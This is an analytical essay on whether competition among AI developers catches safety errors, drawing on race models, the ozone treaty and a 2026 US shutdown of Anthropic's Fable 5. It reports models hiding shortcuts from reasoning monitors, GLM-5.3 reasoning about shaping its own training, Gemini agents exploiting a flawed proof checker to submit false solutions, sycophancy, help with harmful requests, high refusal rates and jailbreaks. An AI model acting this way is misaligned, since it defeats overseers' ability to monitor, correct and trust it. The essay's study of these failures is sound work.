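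Anthropic used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two of its own, many of them long and deliberately strange. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 followed a simulated financial adviser's instructions and recommended risky investments for a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about volatility. The plan would have roughly tripled the adviser's fees.

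Every model except OpenAI's o3 flattered users to some degree. The worst cases, in which a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions, were especially common in GPT-4.1 and in Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. The o3 result was useful because it showed that a developer could largely avoid a fault found in both companies' models.

OpenAI (2025) described different weaknesses in Claude in its companion report, published the same day. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models were also worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, though they were very good at following a developer's instructions over a user's.

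Each company told the other what it had found before both reports came out on 27 August, but it is less clear how much changed as a result. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about limitations in their own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved their tools. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities. It had released GPT-5 earlier that month, which did better on flattery and misuse, and it partly credited a new training method of its own for the progress on misuse. The tests may have confirmed what OpenAI already knew more than they changed its plans.

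The exercise was also limited because the companies were competitors. Each needed the other to relax some safeguards for the tests to run, and both tested models that the public was already using. Anthropic could not use tests that rely on reading a model's private reasoning, so it would have missed the kind of error that Google described the following year.

### Errors inside a training run

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is cheating on its task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), by Google's Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without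 mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about its shortcuts, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought its behaviour had improved much more than it had.

Google reported this error itself, in October 2026. A competitor could hardly have found it, because outsiders cannot inspect Google's training runs. The public account let other developers learn from the mistake, and Google used it to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company also urges the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning transparent.

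Anthropic made a similar mistake more than once. In training Claude Mythos Preview, it accidentally gave the system that scored the model's answers access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The same technical error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was also affected by a separate error of the same kind. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing these errors but criticised its processes, and estimated that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work.

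Competition did not prevent either company from making the mistake, but it did make the mistake harder to excuse. According to Redwood, OpenAI appears to have avoided it through sustained effort, so the others can less easily call it unavoidable. The disclosures also suggest an easy check, which is to review a random sample of episodes. If a fault affects 8 per cent of episodes, a sample of 100 will contain about eight faulty ones, so a developer that knows what to look for will almost certainly find it.

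### An outside study of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Apollo found that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same kind of reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model might behave well in training to keep those goals from being corrected.

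Apollo does not sell a rival model, so this discovery came from an independent specialist more than from a competitor. Apollo also assesses closed models, and its *Scheming research* page lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that included pre-release versions. But an outsider needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3 and study it.

Several groups examined GLM-5.3. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model complete three of 13 simulated cyberattacks and repeatedly break rules in coding tests. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that fairly simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards. Z.ai had delayed the model's release by two weeks for safety testing. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report.

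Apollo published its findings, but that could not change the copies of Z.ai's model that people had already downloaded. Z.ai can act on the findings when it trains its next model, and other developers can check their own models for the same reasoning.

### What competitors keep from one another

The companies in these cases chose to disclose their errors or let others look for them. A company that fears losing customers has a reason to do neither, and is also under pressure to spend less on safety. Nobody knows how many failures companies have kept secret, so the published cases cannot show how often competition brings errors to light.

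Commercial interests can also restrict independent testers. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to process an OpenAI model's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The institute warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In one simulation, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to review records of another OpenAI model's actions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the other model's full reasoning.

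Such a restriction is understandable, because competitors could learn a great deal from a model's full reasoning. But it also excludes reviewers from other companies, and Hayek's case for competition depends on people being able to use different knowledge.

### Competing teams inside one project

A centralised project could try to get the benefits of competition without the secrecy. It might give two teams separate budgets and different methods, and pay a third to find faults in both teams' work. It could keep each team from seeing the other's early results, to avoid the four researchers' mistake, then require them to share everything, including their failures. Independent companies would find that hard to arrange. Hayek would reply that the project can still use only its managers' knowledge, but managers can decide to let a team pursue an idea they do not understand or like.

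Separate teams can still miss errors if nobody is responsible for checking them all. Redwood speculates that Anthropic's errors arose because many groups were building training environments in parallel. Any of them could have exposed the model's reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for preventing it.

An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how dissent can survive within one organisation. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes how researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 AI agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them not to cheat. The agents had a shared library and a channel for complaints. They solved 37 problems in the first hour, then one found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. News of the flaw spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents were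 passing off false solutions to the remaining problems.

Only 14 per cent of the agents used the flaw, including some that had resisted at first, and 62 per cent never noticed it. The other 24 per cent refused to use it, and some reported the cheating and asked for the results to be disqualified. So even copies of a single model can produce objections if they have somewhere to send them. But someone with authority has to read the complaints, and in a centralised project that person may be the one who approved the work.

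Unlike internal teams, outside competitors can publish without the director's approval and continue with a method after she has rejected it. A director could promise to leave the internal teams alone, but Sah and Stiglitz's remark about hierarchies applies here, because people will expect an authority that can intervene to do so. Suppose that after a year one team has the better model, while the other has a safety method that costs twice as much and has given two disappointing results. Ministers will ask why the project is still paying for it. The director can cite the evidence to justify closing the second team, and nobody else will be running the trial that might have proved her wrong.

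## Why can rivals fail to act on a danger they all see?

Rival developers can keep working on a safety method after a single director would have given up on it. But some dangers require everyone to slow down, and then having rivals can stop each developer from acting.

### Two developers and a shared danger

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100, and each can slow down or race. If both choose the same, they split the market equally, but a developer that races while the other slows down takes 80. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that would leave both with nothing. The developers agree that this chance is 10 per cent if both slow down, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Each developer's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, with A's listed first.

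| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| A races | 64, 16 | 30, 30 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 64 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 16 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 30 when they could have had 45 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers already judge the danger correctly, so better safety tests would not help them. A single project that owned both would slow both down, because their total would be 90 instead of 60.

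The outcome changes if racing is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if one developer races and 60 per cent if both do. A now gets only 40 by racing against a slow rival, so neither developer wants to be the first to break an agreement. But A would still race if it expected B to, because it would get 20 instead of 10. A believable promise from B might be enough to slow both down. If two racers faced an 85 per cent chance of disaster, each would expect only 7.5, so A would do better to slow down and get 10, even while B raced.

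These payoffs leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so the public would want the developers to slow down sooner than the developers' own interests require.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger changes with the number of competitors and what they know about one another. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

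A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

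s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Each extra team lowers s, because a team with many rivals would probably have lost by being careful. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
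| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. If it is ahead by 0.1, it takes a tenth of the possible precautions. A team that cannot see how close its rivals are has no such reason to cut its precautions almost to nothing.

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (high μ). In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge if μ and the enmity between teams (e) are both low.

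Reducing enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. With five uninformed teams, the chance falls from 60 to 20 per cent if e falls from 1 to 0.5. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building human-level AI first. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

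The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real developers can watch one another for years, and some newer models include this.

### Where the newer models disagree

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In Gan's baseline, going slower reduces the danger because safety research has longer to catch up, but a laboratory that slows down alone may lose a commercial prize. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the danger removed is at least

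N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. Danger here means the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff.

With three competing laboratories, the threshold is 8.3 per cent. Under a rule that binds all three, it falls to 0.25 per cent, because they take into account all the danger they create and none can win the prize by hurrying. Most of the difference comes from the competition for the prize.

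In Gan's model, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while laboratories under a common rule take 69 months with a 6 per cent chance. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition to match that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. They are better evidence about what drives a race than about how dangerous the real one is.

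Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about rivals left to themselves. Their two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability people can handle safely, rises at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm goes beyond it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how this hazard compares with two cut-offs:

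(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

α (alpha) is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β (beta) is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to the safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep to it, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always raced, so racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium.

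In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead is deciding whether to slow down when its rival always races. For each unit of its current profit, it would earn 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing. So the firm races, even though the difference is tiny and both firms would earn more if both kept to the safe pace.

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make that threat, and in the middle range it is enough to hold them to the safe pace. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether developers can see what their rivals are doing in time to respond.

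The models also differ on openness, but their results are compatible because they concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new models until release makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published all it learned about making models more capable, all would slow to the pace a common rule would set, since none could get ahead. Developers who know only their rivals' test scores can tell how close the race is, but not whether anyone is keeping a promise to slow down. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

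Neither newer model lets developers choose how much safety research to do. Gan fixes it at 5 per cent of computing power. Raising this to 25 per cent for every laboratory lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories respond by racing harder.

Experiments offer some evidence of how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, designed by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose in each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that has chosen unsafe development may lose everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe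 option more often. If companies behave the same way, one that has fallen behind is more likely to cut corners than the leader that regulators are watching. But the game is much simpler than running a company, and players who choose unsafe development risk only their own winnings.

### What developers have promised and done

Some developers have put this reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause attracted criticism, according to Fortune (2025). In a similar footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic argued that its own models would add little risk if a rival was already creating a serious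 danger.

That may be true of any one company, but every company can make the same argument, and the risks add up. The clauses have a reasonable purpose, since the public may be no safer if the most careful developer keeps costly safeguards while a careless one takes its customers. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

If one company refuses to do something, a rival may do it instead. In early 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

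On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder reports that their main argument was that competition puts every company and every country under pressure not to slow down alone.

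This account, from people inside the race, is close to the prisoner's dilemma in the payoff table. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. In its endorsement, reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down. But competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to slow down, and supporting a future rule requires little of it now. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention to protect the profits of companies already in the lead.

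A company can hold back alone despite competition, at least for a few weeks or months. In August, for example, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same month, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Delaying a release is only partial restraint, because the company can still use the model itself and train the next one.

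Employees' fears grew during the autumn. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models.

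The sources were anonymous, and the article does not say what share of employees agreed with them. Both companies responded that they might move more slowly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping it internal does not help rivals restrain one another either, because they cannot see what the model can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, an agreement to keep pace collapses if the delay between building a model and revealing it is long enough.

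The companies' joint response so far concerns checks more than speed. The White House accord of September relies on internal controls and audits, overseen by a committee of each company's board, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from arriving first. Audits might well catch faulty models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

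### When finding outruns fixing

People can also fail to act on a danger because they have too much to fix. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones, and more than 90 per cent were real. By May 2026, maintainers had patched only 97, The Next Web reported.

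People who find a new software flaw usually keep it private for about 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and noted that 168 findings would reach that deadline within the next 30 days. In a later review, five months into the project, VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the published data, which still covered only a small fraction of Anthropic's findings. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how large the backlog is.

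Maintainers leave flaws open because they have too little time to fix them. They gain nothing by it, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. A maintainer has to reproduce each fault and write a repair that breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. The earlier VulnCheck review described the problem as one of using human processes to keep up with discoveries made at machine speed. More independent searchers would add to the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

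Companies that own their code seem to do better. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Such companies can order their engineers to stop other work, which nobody can do across a thousand separate projects. A central fund could pay for more maintainers and decide which repairs were most urgent, but it would still depend on people who know each program well.

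AI developers may face a similar shortage. According to Mills, researchers have not found technical ways to control the most advanced models. If so, each new test that reveals dangerous behaviour gives developers another problem they cannot yet solve, and slowing down may be the only remedy for now.

### The ozone treaty

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a good test of the claim that independent actors cannot coordinate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many companies in many countries made CFCs, and everyone would share the harm.

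In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had also recorded low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as probable errors. The small British team had its own instrument on the ground, so it was the first to publish the loss.

In September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone loss, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They could tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty, so they did not need to get the first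 limits right.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out, because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. So dispersed actors coordinated through a common rule with penalties, which each government enforced at home, without a single authority taking over the chemical industry.

An agreement to cut CFCs was easier to reach than one on AI would be, for several reasons. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs, so the largest player did not face a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the American company that was the biggest producer, expected to sell substitutes. An AI developer that slows down has no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model, and far more money is at stake. Axios reports that roughly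 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

CFC makers also had little to gain from being a few months ahead of their rivals. In AI, a short lead may be very valuable, especially if AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. The ozone negotiators had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, whereas Gan's racing laboratories finish in a year and a half.

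Governments could count CFCs in tonnes, but they have no comparable measure of dangerous AI capability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that much of the best information about automated AI research remains inside companies. They recommend faster work on technology that would let parties who distrust one another verify an agreement, although they are not sure slowing down would do more good than harm.

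Outsiders could detect cheating on the CFC ban by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, but a large one needs chips and electricity that inspectors might be able to track.

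## How well do governments correct errors when they step in?

Governments took 13 years to get from a warning about the ozone layer to a treaty, but they can act much faster. In June 2026, the US government heard of a fault in an AI model on a Thursday and got the developer to withdraw the model worldwide by Friday night. A competitor can publicise a rival's fault or win over its customers, but unlike a government, it cannot shut down the rival's model. It therefore matters how well officials judge when to use this power, and how quickly their mistakes are corrected.

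### Nineteen days without Fable

The dispute began with Anthropic's Mythos, which could exploit software flaws as well as find them. In April, Anthropic gave it to 12 American firms, and then to about 40 more, so they could repair their systems before attackers caught up. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how trust then broke down. Officials approved a list of 111 further organisations, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military use of its models. By early June the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, was pressing for emergency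 export controls.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

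A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

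Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

Accounts of what happened that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had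 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

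The letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk had little to do with Amazon's discovery. Officials were also worried about the jailbreak and about whom Anthropic had been giving Mythos to. These worries call for different remedies. A developer can fix a weak safeguard or cut off a suspicious customer without withdrawing a model from everyone. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, an order aimed at foreigners would have left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak.

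Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak from the first evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Anthropic had given the same tasks to less capable models, and that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

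Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself, but some outsiders agreed with it. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers, because they could get the same help elsewhere.

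The government's best argument was more about future jailbreaks than this one. Anthropic says that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. An official who believes that, and who thinks the company is brushing off an early warning, has some reason not to wait. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

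It is harder to establish what officials knew. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing unit (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. Members of Congress had already asked for the factual basis and the technical evaluation on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). It is still unclear whether anyone in government tried the same tasks on a weaker model before the order went out.

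The government's decision harmed others. Users lost a model they had begun to rely on, and companies using Mythos to find flaws in their own software had to stop. Anthropic lost sales just as it was preparing to list its shares. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics thought the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

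The known technical change was modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to report malicious activity and to work with the government on future releases. Those promises probably mattered more to officials than the classifier did, because they apply to models that do not exist yet.

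### Fast to stop, slow to restart

Dispersed observers noticed the fault in two days. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak was still found by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, offers its models to customers and builds models of its own.

The news then reached someone with authority within hours, but largely by luck. Jassy had a call scheduled with the White House, and a cabinet secretary was willing to talk to him. The hospital pharmacist who notices dangerous advice about painkillers has neither advantage. Quick reports from chief executives may also be distorted, because executives pass on their researchers' findings without the details, and some of them compete with the company they are reporting.

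The department acted quickly because it used a tool it already had. An "is-informed" letter privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and Kessler's bureau can issue one without the approvals that an ordinary licence decision needs. But the bureau had never used one like this. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, did not count as an export. Anthropic could then comply within hours because it had kept the model's weights, but the same letter could not have recalled an open-weight model.

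If officials thought there was a one-in-fifty chance that the jailbreak gave attackers something new and serious, shutting the model down for a weekend could still have been sensible, even though 49 out of 50 such shutdowns would be unnecessary. But that reasoning only justifies a shutdown for as long as it takes to find out whether the danger is real. Trying Amazon's questions on GPT-5.5 should take an afternoon, and Anthropic had told the public the likely result on the first night. The first few days therefore seem much easier to defend than the following two weeks. Some of that time was spent training the new classifier, but if the danger was as slight as Anthropic's comparison suggests, that would not have required keeping the model from everyone.

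The shutdown did less damage than it might have because development was decentralised and customers could switch to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic's older models. If a single national project had made the only frontier model, officials might have been reluctant to shut it down even if it were truly dangerous.

### A licence in practice

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 without waiting for an order of its own. It released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said that officials had requested it. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch. OpenAI has not said that the review found anything wrong with the model, and an administration official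 had told Axios in June that no other model reached the level of Mythos.

This is the de facto licensing that Conner described in October on the legal website Lawfare. He argues more fully for the Center for American Progress that no single step created a licence. The June order was voluntary on paper and OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just watched the government disable a competitor's best product. When a congressman asked what would bring the next laboratory forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

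A licence can be a good way to prevent errors, and Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But under an unwritten licence, developers must guess what will satisfy the licensor, so cautious ones may hold back good models or block harmless requests.

The framework that was meant to supply the rules is still largely secret. The administration briefed a handful of technology firms on it in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Other firms had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what it involved. The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the text, the participants' names and the legal authority behind the framework, then sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework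 only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the official index of the withheld material, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages and dated 31 July. A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, covers the legal authority. The other 28 records are notices to AI companies about which partners may use a model before its release.

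Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published list of the hacking tasks that trigger a review would help developers train models to fall just short of triggering one, and the names of early users come from confidential customer lists. Secrecy about the legal authority is harder to justify, because knowing which statute allows officials to hold back a model would not help anyone carry out an attack. The government cited only the protection of internal deliberations and legal advice as grounds for withholding that record, not national security.

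### How an outsider could catch the gatekeeper's mistakes

If the government approves a dangerous model, the harm the model causes may reveal the error. Even then, the public might not learn that officials had reviewed the model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. If the government wrongly holds back a model, there is no accident to prompt an investigation.

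The mistake in June, if it was one, was unusually easy to examine. Fable had been public for three days, so many people had used it. Anthropic published its side of the dispute and showed Amazon's report to an independent expert, and weaker models were available for comparison. None of this would be true of a model the government stopped before release. Its developer would be the only outsider able to show that officials were wrong, and would need their goodwill for its next model. Review before release may prevent more harm than a recall, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

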